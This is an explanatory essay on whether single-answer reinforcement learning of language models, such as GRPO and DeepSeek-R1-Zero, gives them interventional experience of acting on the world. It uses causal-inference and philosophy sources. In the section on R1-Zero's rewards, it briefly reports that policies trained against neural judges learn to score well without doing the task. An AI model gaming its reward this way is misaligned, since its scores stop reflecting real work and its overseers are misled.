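# Single-answer reinforcement learning as experience of acting on the world

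## What happens in single-answer training, and what is an intervention?

Single-answer reinforcement learning is a way of training language models to reason. The model receives a problem, usually a mathematical one, writes out its working and gives one final answer. A program marks the answer right or wrong, and this mark is the only feedback. Training then adjusts the model so that the kind of working that led to right answers becomes slightly more likely, and the process repeats with other problems for thousands of rounds. Researchers class the method under "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which also includes training on code that a computer marks by running it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this family of methods plays a crucial role in recent reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1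 to DeepSeek's R1.

Single-answer training has also become a test case in an argument about agency. A language model is first trained to predict text that people wrote. Critics argue that such a model has never acted on anything and experienced the consequences, and that a capable agent would need to have done so. The common reply is that reinforcement learning provides this experience. How much of it single-answer training provides depends on what the model and its environment exchange during a training step, and on how acting on a system differs from observing it.

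### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The policy is the rule that gives these probabilities. It is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

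Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has been trained to predict recorded text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that product over a huge collection of texts. A good base model can therefore continue a mathematics problem with something that looks like a solution, and sometimes the solution is correct. Single-answer training depends on these correct solutions, as the arithmetic below shows.

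Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The stored correct answer, called the answer key, is 24. The training software has the model produce several attempts, which researchers often call "rollouts". Each attempt is a complete output, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. The attempts differ because each token is chosen partly by chance. In this example, two of eight attempts end in 24, and the other six end in wrong answers such as 20, 22 and 12.

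A program called the checker compares each final answer with the answer key and returns a reward, the number that training tries to raise. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. An attempt that factorises 360 correctly but makes a mistake in the last multiplication gets 0, while one that goes wrong but ends with a lucky guess of 24 gets 1. Lu and colleagues count such guesses among the weak or misleading examples that this coarse marking lets through. The checker also does not identify the error or give the right answer.

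Next the rewards have to become an instruction for changing the weights. The recipe that most of this work uses, or varies, is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to do, and compared the reward with that estimate. GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

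advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The positive total, 2 × 1.73, cancels the negative total, 6 × 0.58, up to rounding. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

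| Right attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

A lone success gets a strong push up, and a lone failure in an otherwise perfect group gets a strong push down. (Some versions divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the variance, which would turn +1.73 into +1.62. Nothing here hangs on it.)

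The update then changes the weights to make each token in an attempt more probable, given the text before it, if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The effect grows with the size of the advantage. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the update treats the line that solved the problem and the digression before it the same way.

Two mechanisms limit how much each update changes the policy. The first is clipping. Once an attempt's probability under the new policy is far enough from its probability under the old one, the objective offers no further gain for moving it in the same direction. The second is a penalty on the distance between the current policy and a frozen reference copy. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After the update, most methods discard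 the attempts and start again with new problems.

In the first and last rows of the table, the eight attempts are all wrong or all right, so every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero here, so practical versions, like the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), add a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) The model learns nothing about the problem from such a group. The reference penalty, if there is one, still changes the weights, but it carries no information about which answers were right.

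*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these cases silent groups and calculates how often they occur. If each attempt has probability p of being right, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% for a problem the model gets right half the time, about 10% at a success rate of one in four, and about 92% at one in a hundred. So a problem far beyond the base model's ability usually has no effect when it comes up in training.

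A small experiment in safety training may show the same effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO produced no learning on a set of 30 prompts and began to work only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. Each prompt in the small set appeared about 80 times, and a prompt would have stopped contributing to learning once all its attempts scored the same. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the study doesn't report how many groups of attempts had identical scores.

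In the textbook account of reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues set out, an agent in some state takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state that depends partly on the action. Many methods for language models simplify this by treating the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and the prompts as independent of one another. Statisticians call this simpler problem a contextual bandit, in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect the next state. Single-answer training has the same structure. The pipeline that Lu and colleagues describe draws the next problems at random from the training set, regardless of how the model answered the last ones.

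### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best documented public case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek first described it in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The better-known R1 went through several further stages, including fine-tuning on conversational examples and rewards from networks that imitate human preferences. R1-Zero is the cleaner case because DeepSeek applied only reinforcement learning to the base model.

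The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the preprint, the tokens came from plain web pages and e-books, some of which turned out to contain answers written by OpenAI's models.

Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 after step 8,200. For speed, the software generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches. By the later batches, the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts, and the clip limits the effect of this mismatch. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy was light, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy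 every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the base model over the whole run.

In their methods section, Guo and colleagues give equal weight to an accuracy reward for the answer and a format reward for placing the reasoning between a designated pair of tags. Their introduction describes the reward as based only on the correctness of the final answer. The 0 or 1 in the worked example is the accuracy reward alone. Once every attempt in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The format reward could matter more early in training, when a group of sixteen wrong answers would still produce a learning signal about layout if some attempts had the tags and others lacked them.

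The accuracy rule for mathematics is as simple as in the example. The final answer is a number, an expression or an equation, and it earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The preprint lists 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 15,000 logic problems, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A blind guess on a science question earns the full reward between one time in eight and one time in four. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's finished program on hidden tests. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge any of the reasoning tasks because it had found that, during long training, the policy tends to find ways of scoring well with such a judge without doing the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

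The model receives no outside information during an attempt. Guo and colleagues list R1's inability to use tools such as search engines or calculators among its limitations. R1-Zero itself generated every token after the problem statement, up to tens of thousands of them, before the checker ran. The reward never appears as text the model could read. It goes to the update rule and affects the model only by changing its weights.

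On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the procedure raised the model's accuracy on single attempts from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Other laboratories took notice, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls the model "quite influential". The model appears to learn by trial and error, which sounds like experience of acting. Determining whether it is requires a stricter definition of acting.

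### Observation and intervention

The stricter notion comes from the study of cause and effect. An observation is data a learner receives without setting any of the variables in it. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Someone who records the temperature of a room every hour is observing, but intervenes if they set the heating to a temperature of their own choosing.

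Most current work on causal inference builds on the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates them with aspirin. The seeing question is how often a person takes an aspirin when they have a headache, which one could learn from a diary. The doing question is what happens to the headache if the person takes an aspirin now. The imagining question is whether yesterday's headache would have gone away if the person had taken an aspirin, when in fact they took none. This last kind is called a counterfactual question.

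The first two are written differently. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that one observes X to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)), which uses Pearl's do-operator, is the probability of Y when something sets X to x from outside. In a diagram of the variables with arrows from causes to effects, do(X = x) removes every arrow that points into X and leaves the others alone, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains.

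In the aspirin diary, headaches and aspirins turn up on the same days because headaches lead people to take aspirin. A reader who took this pattern as the effect of the pill could conclude that aspirin causes headaches. The do-operator avoids this mistake by removing the arrow from headache to pill, which leaves only the pill's effect on the headache.

These levels form a strict hierarchy, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Even complete knowledge of which things occur together does not generally determine what would happen under an intervention. Finding that out requires either an assumption about the causal arrows that comes from elsewhere, or intervening and observing the result.

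### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, uses a small example to show what goes wrong when a predictor of recorded behaviour starts to act. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A learner has recordings of the expert's games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

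Let Θ be the box that holds the prize, A the box that the player opens, and O the outcome. The expert opens box 1 in half the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and every game ends with the prize. The recordings therefore give P(prize | A = 1) = 1 and P(prize | A = 2) = 1, which is exactly right as a prediction about the expert.

Now the learner plays. It doesn't know where the prize is, and the recordings favour neither box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Suppose it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the learner assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the same reasoning would have made it certain of box 2. The learner has mistaken its own random choice for evidence about where the prize is, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

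The error lies in the arrows. In the expert's games an arrow runs from Θ to A, because the expert's knowledge determined the choice, and another runs from Θ to the outcome. Θ is thus a hidden common cause of the choice and the outcome, which statisticians call a confounder. When the learner picks blindly, the arrow from Θ to A is gone, and the right way to handle the pick is as an intervention. Picking box 1 then leaves the odds on the prize's location where they were:

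P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = 1/2

The chance of finding the prize follows by averaging over both arrangements:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Treating the choice as evidence makes the prize certain, and treating it as an intervention leaves it at one half, which is plainly correct.

A variation that Ortega and colleagues mention also shows why the hierarchy is strict. Suppose the causation ran the other way, so that the expert picks a box at random and a stagehand who sees the pick slips the prize into that box. The recordings would look the same as before, with a prize in every game, but opening box 1 would now guarantee the learner the prize. The learner couldn't tell the two arrangements apart from any number of recordings, but if it picked a box itself and found a frog, that single game would rule out the stagehand.

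The learner learns nothing from its pick until the box opens. Once the frog comes out of box 1, the prize must be in box 2, and the calculation that treats the pick as an intervention correctly gives this a probability of 1. The calculation that treats the pick as evidence gives no answer, because it had assigned the frog a probability of zero and can't update on an event it had ruled out. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

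The mistake compounds over a longer game. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that did not know the best arm played six runs of twenty rounds. In three runs, it treated its own past pulls as evidence, so it took having pulled an arm as a sign that the arm was good. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected five payouts. In another, it mostly pulled arm 2. It settled on arm 1, the best, in only one. In the other three runs, it treated its past pulls as interventions, tried more arms early on, and came to favour arm 1 every time. Three runs of each kind are weak statistical evidence, but the mechanism follows from the mathematics, and the runs only illustrate it.

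The same mistake can occur in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, agrees when the customer says it serves tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when next asked. The transcript contains both the assistant's statement and the customer's, and a plain text predictor treats both as evidence about the menu. It should treat only the customer's words as observations and the assistant's own words as interventions.

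How much this matters depends on what is hidden from the learner. If the learner can see where the prize is before it chooses, there is no confounder, and conditioning on the choice gives the same prediction as intervening. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that in many practical settings, the observations reveal so much about the situation that the delusion is barely noticeable. The problem is worst when the text omits a lot and the learner has no way to find it out.

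Ortega and colleagues argue that more recordings would not, in general, solve this problem. They describe a teaching method that does work, but it needs a live expert who knows the hidden facts. The learner makes its own choice, and the expert then reveals what the right choice would have been at that point. With recordings alone, the learner's choice will sometimes differ from the recorded one, and the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's choice doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that game. Even data containing every possible sequence of choices and outcomes would not be enough, because the hidden fact also affected which sequences occurred and how often. In 2021 they regarded the problem as open.

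In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent does not mistake its own action for evidence, because it is outside the probabilistic model and its action only selects which distribution the next outcome comes from. Ortega and colleagues note that this gives the same update as the do-operator.

Nearly everything in a base model's training text is observation, because other people chose the words, for reasons the text often leaves out, and the model set none of the variables. Ortega and colleagues report a widespread view that such models do not understand the effects of their own actions, and *Causal Parrots* (2023) claims more bluntly in its subtitle that large language models may talk causality but are not causal. Such models are said to lack interventional experience, meaning outcomes that follow from the learner's own actions on a system outside it and that reach the learner. Reinforcement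 learning is the standard proposed remedy. It at least looks like the right kind of remedy when it is agentic, with the model taking many actions, such as tool calls, and reading the results as it goes. Single-answer training is the hardest case for this proposal. The model produces its own answer and receives a mark that depends on it, but a program computes that mark from an answer key that existed before the attempt, and it is far from obvious that anything in this process counts as an intervention.

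## Does giving a checked answer count as an intervention?

Single-answer training closely resembles the game with the prize and the frog. The answer key corresponds to the hidden prize, the model's final answer to the box it opens, and the mark to what it finds inside. When a model is asked how many divisors 360 has and answers 24, it sets a variable itself, and the mark depends on that variable. But the answer changes nothing except the mark. Whether the model has acted on anything depends on which of these facts one considers more important, and there are reasonable arguments for each.

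### The case that it does

The philosopher James Woodward based an influential account of causation on the idea of intervention. Woodward (2000) describes an intervention as an idealised experimental manipulation in which someone changes a variable X to find out whether another variable Y depends on it. Any change in Y must come about only through the change in X.

A group of attempts at one problem fits this description well. The problem, the answer key and the model's weights stay the same across the group. Only the random numbers used to pick tokens differ, and these can affect the accuracy reward only through the final answer. In the expert's games, private knowledge of the prize linked the choice of box to its contents, but nothing similar links the model's answer to the key. The problem influences both the answer and the key, but because it stays constant across the group, it cannot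 produce a misleading pattern.

So the group resembles a small randomised experiment. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, make a similar argument about training on readers' reactions. If readers choose what they read, their ratings are misleading. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on the ratings may learn that readers like hateful text. Assigning texts at random removes the problem, because readers' tastes no longer affect which texts they see. The argument concerns human readers, so extending it to a checker is an analogy, though a fairly close one. In one respect the checker is a better subject, because it treats the eighth attempt exactly as it treated the first, whereas reading one text can change how a person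 reacts to the next.

In this experiment, the advantage estimates how much better one response did than the others. In the group with two right answers out of eight, each right attempt has a mark of 1, and the other seven attempts average 1/7 because one of them is right. The right attempt therefore beats their average by 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. GRPO includes the attempt itself in the group mean and gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is 7/8 of 0.857. This factor is the same for every attempt in the group, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is a scaled comparison between one treatment and the average of the rest.

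The treatment is the whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. Comparing two attempts shows which scored better, but not which line made the difference, much as a trial of a ten-drug mixture doesn't show which drug worked. The experiment also covers only answers the model gives. Lin and colleagues require a condition they call overlap, which means that any text the improved model might produce must have had some chance of appearing in the experiment. In single-answer training, a correct answer can meet this condition and still be so rare that no attempt in the group contains it.

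Ortega and colleagues warn that if a large amount of a model's own text enters its training data, retraining on that data will only confirm the model's biases. Single-answer training also retrains a model on text it wrote, but the warning doesn't apply because the mark, unlike the text, is an effect of what the model did. This is another argument for counting a checked answer as an intervention.

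### The case that it does not

The mark depends only on whether the answer equals the key, by a rule fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues assume that each reader has a potential outcome for every text, which is the reaction the reader would have to it. Most of these reactions are never known, which is why researchers need experiments. With a checker, anyone who has the key can write down all the potential outcomes at once. Finding the right answer also shows the mark for every other answer, because if 24 is right, every other number is wrong.

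Describing single-answer training as a contextual bandit, with one decision per problem, strengthens the case. In Liu and colleagues' version, the whole objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. Each response leads only to a reward, so an agent with this objective never needs to know about any other effects of its actions.

Giving a checked answer is a minimal case even among bandit problems. The slot machine in Ortega and colleagues' simulation paid out partly by chance, so a player needed many pulls to tell the arms apart. Liu and colleagues point out that a checker's mark is deterministic or nearly deterministic. The difficulty therefore shifts from estimating the reward to finding one of the rare responses that earn it.

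An attempt contains thousands of decisions, one for each token, and each decision changes the state, but only by adding a token to the end of the text. That rule holds with certainty for every problem, and everyone knew it before training began. Writing "360 = 8 × 45" adds that line to the text but gives the model no information about how anything else responds. What comes next may well depend on that line, but the model writes that too.

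The attempt ends once the model answers. The player who found a frog knew to open the other box next time, but a model that answers 22 never reads that 22 was wrong, and its next problem is unrelated.

### Four tests

Both cases are sound as far as they go, because they rely on different requirements for acting. There are four, and they come apart:

1. The learner sets the action.
2. The action falls on a system outside the learner.
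3. The result returns to the learner.
4. Nobody could have computed the result from the problem alone.

Single-answer training clearly meets the requirement that the learner set the action, because the policy and a random draw determine every token after the problem statement. The base model, by contrast, was trained on text in which people had chosen every word.

The model's final answer acts on an outside system, because it goes to a separate program that compares it with a file the model cannot read. The reasoning before it affects only the model's own later tokens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an account like Woodward's counts an explanation of a computation as causal if it correctly describes how the outputs vary under interventions on the inputs. On Woodward's view, then, submitting 24 rather than 22 causes the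 program to return 1. Some philosophers instead group such explanations with non-causal ones, and one might doubt that anyone can intervene on a computation at all. Even on Woodward's view, the training only just meets the requirement of acting on an outside system, because the checker, oddly, keeps no trace of the answer.

Whether the result returns to the learner depends on what one calls the learner. Nothing returns to the model as it works through one attempt, but the mark does return to the network whose weights change over the whole run. In R1-Zero's case, the update blended that mark with the marks of 511 other attempts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as adapting one's behaviour from experience of interacting with an environment, and it allows the adaptation to take place either in the weights or in the context, the text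 from which the model works. That seems right, since an animal can learn to avoid a food without a written record of the meal.

The training fails the requirement that nobody could have computed the result beforehand. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, each divisor contains zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. Anyone who has done this calculation knows what mark each possible answer should get before the model answers.

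There are exceptions, where a mark gives the model information it couldn't have worked out from the question. The key may contain a typing error, or the checker may reject a correct answer written as "24.0", and no reasoning about divisors would reveal either mistake. Some of the science questions in DeepSeek's training set could also be exceptions, since they may depend on a measured quantity that nobody could derive from the wording. But someone else made that measurement, and the model's answer doesn't affect the thing they measured, so the mark shows only whether the answer agrees with the record.

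The table compares single-answer training with predicting recorded text and with pressing the buttons of an unfamiliar device.

| Requirement | Predicting recorded text | Single-answer training | Pressing buttons on an unknown device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner sets the action | No | Yes | Yes |
| The action falls on an outside system | No | Yes, on a checker that keeps no trace of it | Yes |
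| The result returns to the learner | No, since it took no action | Only to the weights, after the attempt | Yes, after each press |
| Nobody could compute the result from the problem | Yes, for much of the text | No, apart from faulty keys and the like | Yes |

The bottom row is a slight problem for the view that single-answer training supplies what base models lack. Although the model acts during this training, it gets hardly any facts about the world that no one could have deduced. The base model gets many such facts from recorded text, without acting.

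### Eight answers and eight button presses

Counting the possibilities for the device in the last column shows how much depends on the result being new information. DeepSeek's science questions had at most eight options. A multiple-choice question with eight options and exactly one right answer has eight possible answer keys. A box with eight buttons and a lamp can be wired in 2⁸ = 256 ways, because each button either lights the lamp or doesn't, and the behaviour of one button shows nothing about another.

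Someone who presses each button once finds out which of the 256 boxes this is, because each press halves the possibilities, from 256 to 128, then to 64, and so on down to one. With the question, a right first guess identifies the key, so the other seven attempts add nothing about it. A wrong first guess rules out only one of the eight options. A wrong guess is even less informative when the answer can be any whole number, as in the divisor problem, where the six wrong attempts ruled out only 20, 22, 12 and perhaps a few more.

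This box is also about as simple as a device can be. In a more complex one, the effect of a button could depend on the buttons pressed before it, so that one button lights the lamp only after another has been pressed. There are 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, sequences of eight presses, and the person at the box can use what the lamp does after each press to choose the next. Eight attempts at a problem can't build on each other this way, because each one starts from the same problem and the checker is in the same state each time.

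Someone who learns what the buttons do can also use that knowledge later to keep the lamp off. Knowing that the correct answer to one problem is 24 has no further use once training moves on, although the working that produced it may. A good enough mathematician could also solve the problem without any of the eight attempts, whereas even a very clever person would have to press the buttons to learn what they do.

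### Sutton on mathematics and the world

Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, makes nearly the same distinction. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why reinforcement learning on top of language models was not a promising direction. Patel said that models had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting mathematics right, and he saw no reason why this couldn't extend to other domains.

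Sutton replied that mathematics is different. Working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation and resembles what his field calls planning, which means calculating good actions from a model of the environment that one already has. "The empirical world has to be learned," he said. "You have to learn the consequences." A chess program that knows the rules can calculate what follows from a bishop move without playing it, but a robot that has never touched ice can't calculate how far it will slide.

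Sutton granted that a model trained on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. He was harsher about predicting text, which he refused to call a goal because it doesn't influence what comes next: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Single-answer training does better by this standard, because the answer influences the mark.

The same interview contains a more exact way to see what is missing. Sutton divides an agent into four parts:

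- a policy, which selects actions
- a value function, which estimates how well things are going
- a perception component, which works out the agent's current situation
- a transition model, which predicts what will happen if the agent does one thing or another

He says that an agent learns its transition model from everything it senses after acting, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of this. Single-answer training updates the policy, and GRPO has no learned value function. The model gets the whole problem at the start, so it has no changing situation to track, and the only transitions append a token. Training gives it nothing to build a transition model of anything else from.

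Yet Sutton's essay with David Silver, written earlier that year, seems to count mathematics as experience. Silver and Sutton define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and their first example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the developers' paper on the system, likewise credits "learning at scale from grounded experience" for a result equivalent to a silver medal at the 2024 Olympiad. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the new era from AlphaProof, though they write only that the transition "may have already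 started".

Directly after AlphaProof, they mention DeepSeek's work on informal mathematics, the kind of training discussed here. They describe it as replacing data from experts with data the model generates itself, but they don't say that the model interacts with anything. They clearly think well of the work, since near the end of the section on why the change is coming now, they cite it alongside AlphaProof as evidence that reinforcement learning can solve open-ended problems in rich reasoning spaces.

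Elsewhere, the essay sets conditions that single-answer training doesn't meet. It calls for agents that live in long streams of experience, but in single-answer training each problem is a separate snippet. It calls for rewards that measure the consequences of an action, but an answer key is a judgement that someone made beforehand. It also says that computing by writing text to itself does not connect a model to the external world. An agent that learns to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. One trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and only experiments could have corrected it.

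The interview and the essay conflict less than they first seem to, because they use different tests. In the essay, data count as experience if the agent produced them rather than people. In the interview, Sutton is concerned with whether the agent could have worked out the consequences without trying anything. AlphaProof produced its own data, and a proof assistant responds to each step, but those responses follow from the rules of logic. AlphaProof can therefore be learning from experience in the essay's sense and still be closer to planning than to finding out how the world behaves. The same is true of single-answer training, which involves less interaction.

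### A reasoner that cannot work out the answer

The best reply in defense of single-answer training accepts that the mark follows from the problem but denies that this matters, because knowing the problem gives you the answer only if you can solve it. Textbook probability theory assumes a reasoner who is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, and such a reasoner would learn nothing from the mark. Real models have no such certainty. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero got most of its attempts at competition problems wrong, and on many of those problems the answer was, for practical purposes, hidden from it.

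The calculation from the box game fits this reply neatly. Suppose a model gives 24 a probability of one quarter. Answering 24 doesn't make 24 any more likely to be correct:

P(key = 24 | do(answer = 24)) = P(key = 24) = 1/4

If the mark is 1, the learner's probability that its answer is correct should rise to 1, and if the mark is 0, it should fall to 0. Either way, the learner gains new information. A model that can't solve the problem is like the player who can't see where the prize is, even if a perfect mathematician could deduce the answer.

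The reply is right that the marks give the model new information. R1-Zero's accuracy could hardly have risen as it did otherwise. Requiring that nobody could have computed the result is therefore too strict as a test of whether learning takes place. A fairer test would require only that this learner could not have computed it, which is often true in single-answer training.

It doesn't follow that the model has learned how anything responds to it. The model could work out the mark by thinking more, but it couldn't work out what an unknown button does by thought alone. More importantly, the model didn't need to act to learn the mark. If the answer key were printed beside the problem, a reader would know what mark every possible answer would receive without submitting any. The recordings of the expert's games were different, because only a player's own choice could rule out the stagehand. Interventions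 matter to a learner chiefly because they settle questions like that one, and a printed key leaves no such question open about the checker.

The answer key doesn't show which of the model's own lines of reasoning lead to the key's answer, 24. The model has to write them out to find out. The attempts are therefore genuine trials, but they mostly test the model's own reasoning.

A defender could still object that anyone with the unknown device's circuit diagram can compute its behavior too. But the person pressing the buttons doesn't have the diagram, whereas the text of a mathematics problem already contains everything that determines the answer. Games raise a harder objection. The rules of chess and Go determine the result of every sequence of moves, so by the strict version of the test, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself both games, received no news either. Yet Silver and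 Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies, and it would be perverse to say that it learned nothing from playing. They assign such systems to an earlier "era of simulation", in which agents mastered closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not move on to open-ended reality. Anyone who says that AlphaZero learned from experience should probably say the same of a model that learns mathematics from marks, though neither found out how anything behaves beyond the rules it started with.

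### Facts that nobody can change

An intervention needs a variable that could take another value, and a mathematical fact has only one. Woodward (2018) considers this kind of case in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, where he loosens his theory to allow explanations that show what would have happened if things had been different, but without describing the result of an intervention. He also allows explanations based on generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons.

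The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each of his two main types of case. The first is that, given some natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three-dimensional space but not in spaces with more dimensions. The number of dimensions seems to explain the stability, but nobody can change that number. The second is the puzzle of whether a walker can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once. People can intervene by building or demolishing a bridge, which may change the answer. But the layout is linked to the answer by a mathematical theorem, and on this view that makes the explanation non-causal.

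A checked answer involves both arithmetic and cause and effect. If the model changes its answer from 22 to 24, the answer becomes correct by arithmetic, and the change also causes the program to return 1 instead of 0. The fact that 360 has 24 divisors resembles the dimensions of space in that no one can change it, although the encyclopedia doesn't extend that example to arithmetic. Editing the answer key to read 23 would change which attempts earn a reward, but not how many divisors 360 has. Replacing 360 with 361, which has three divisors, would only make the question about a different fact.

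Not every philosopher accepts the division. According to the encyclopedia, Michael Strevens regards even the Königsberg explanation as causal, because the mathematics represents the structure that limits where a walker can go. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, use the equations of causal modelling to represent changes to mathematics itself and to trace what would then differ in the physical world. If their method works, it makes sense to ask what would follow if arithmetic were different. Asking that may help a philosopher explain something, but a learner can't try the changes, which Baron and colleagues themselves call impossible.

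### What each definition implies

A sampled answer is an intervention in Pearl's sense with respect to the checker. It also fits Woodward's description, because the accuracy reward changes only through the answer. Even the fuller notion of interventional experience literally applies if the learner is the network and the system is the checker. People who say that reinforcement learning lets a language model act and learn from the result are therefore right about single-answer training.

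However, the critics' complaint was about the world, and giving a checked answer hardly counts as an intervention if the model must learn something about the world from it. Apart from revealing faulty keys and the checker's quirks, the marks contain almost no information about how anything outside the model responds to its actions. Each time R1-Zero attempted a mathematics problem, it acted on a program that compared its answer with a stored one, and the program applied the same rule throughout training.

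## What does the model learn, if not how the world responds?

The marks made R1-Zero much better at competition problems, so it must have learned something from them other than how the world responds. The usual explanation is that it learned a search policy, a rule for which lines of reasoning to try, check, drop or continue before answering. On the divisor problem, a model with a good search policy factorises 360 instead of listing the divisors from memory, and rechecks the multiplication if the total looks wrong.

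It is a little surprising that reinforcement learning teaches this, because the method strengthens actions that lead to reward, and a line of working brings no reward by itself and changes nothing outside the model. Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied when such a method would select thinking at all in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. Their mathematical model is also the most exact account available of what single-answer training reinforces.

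### Thought states and thought actions

Textbooks formalize reinforcement learning, with its environment states, actions and rewards, as a Markov decision process. This usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The value of a state under a policy, written v, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

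Hanna and Corrado add a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. The policy takes the environment state s and the thought state τ as input and selects either an environment action or a thought action.

| | Environment action | Thought action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Changes by the environment's own rule | Stays the same |
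| Thought state | Stays the same | Changes |
| Reward | Whatever the environment pays | 0 |
| Time used | One step | One step |

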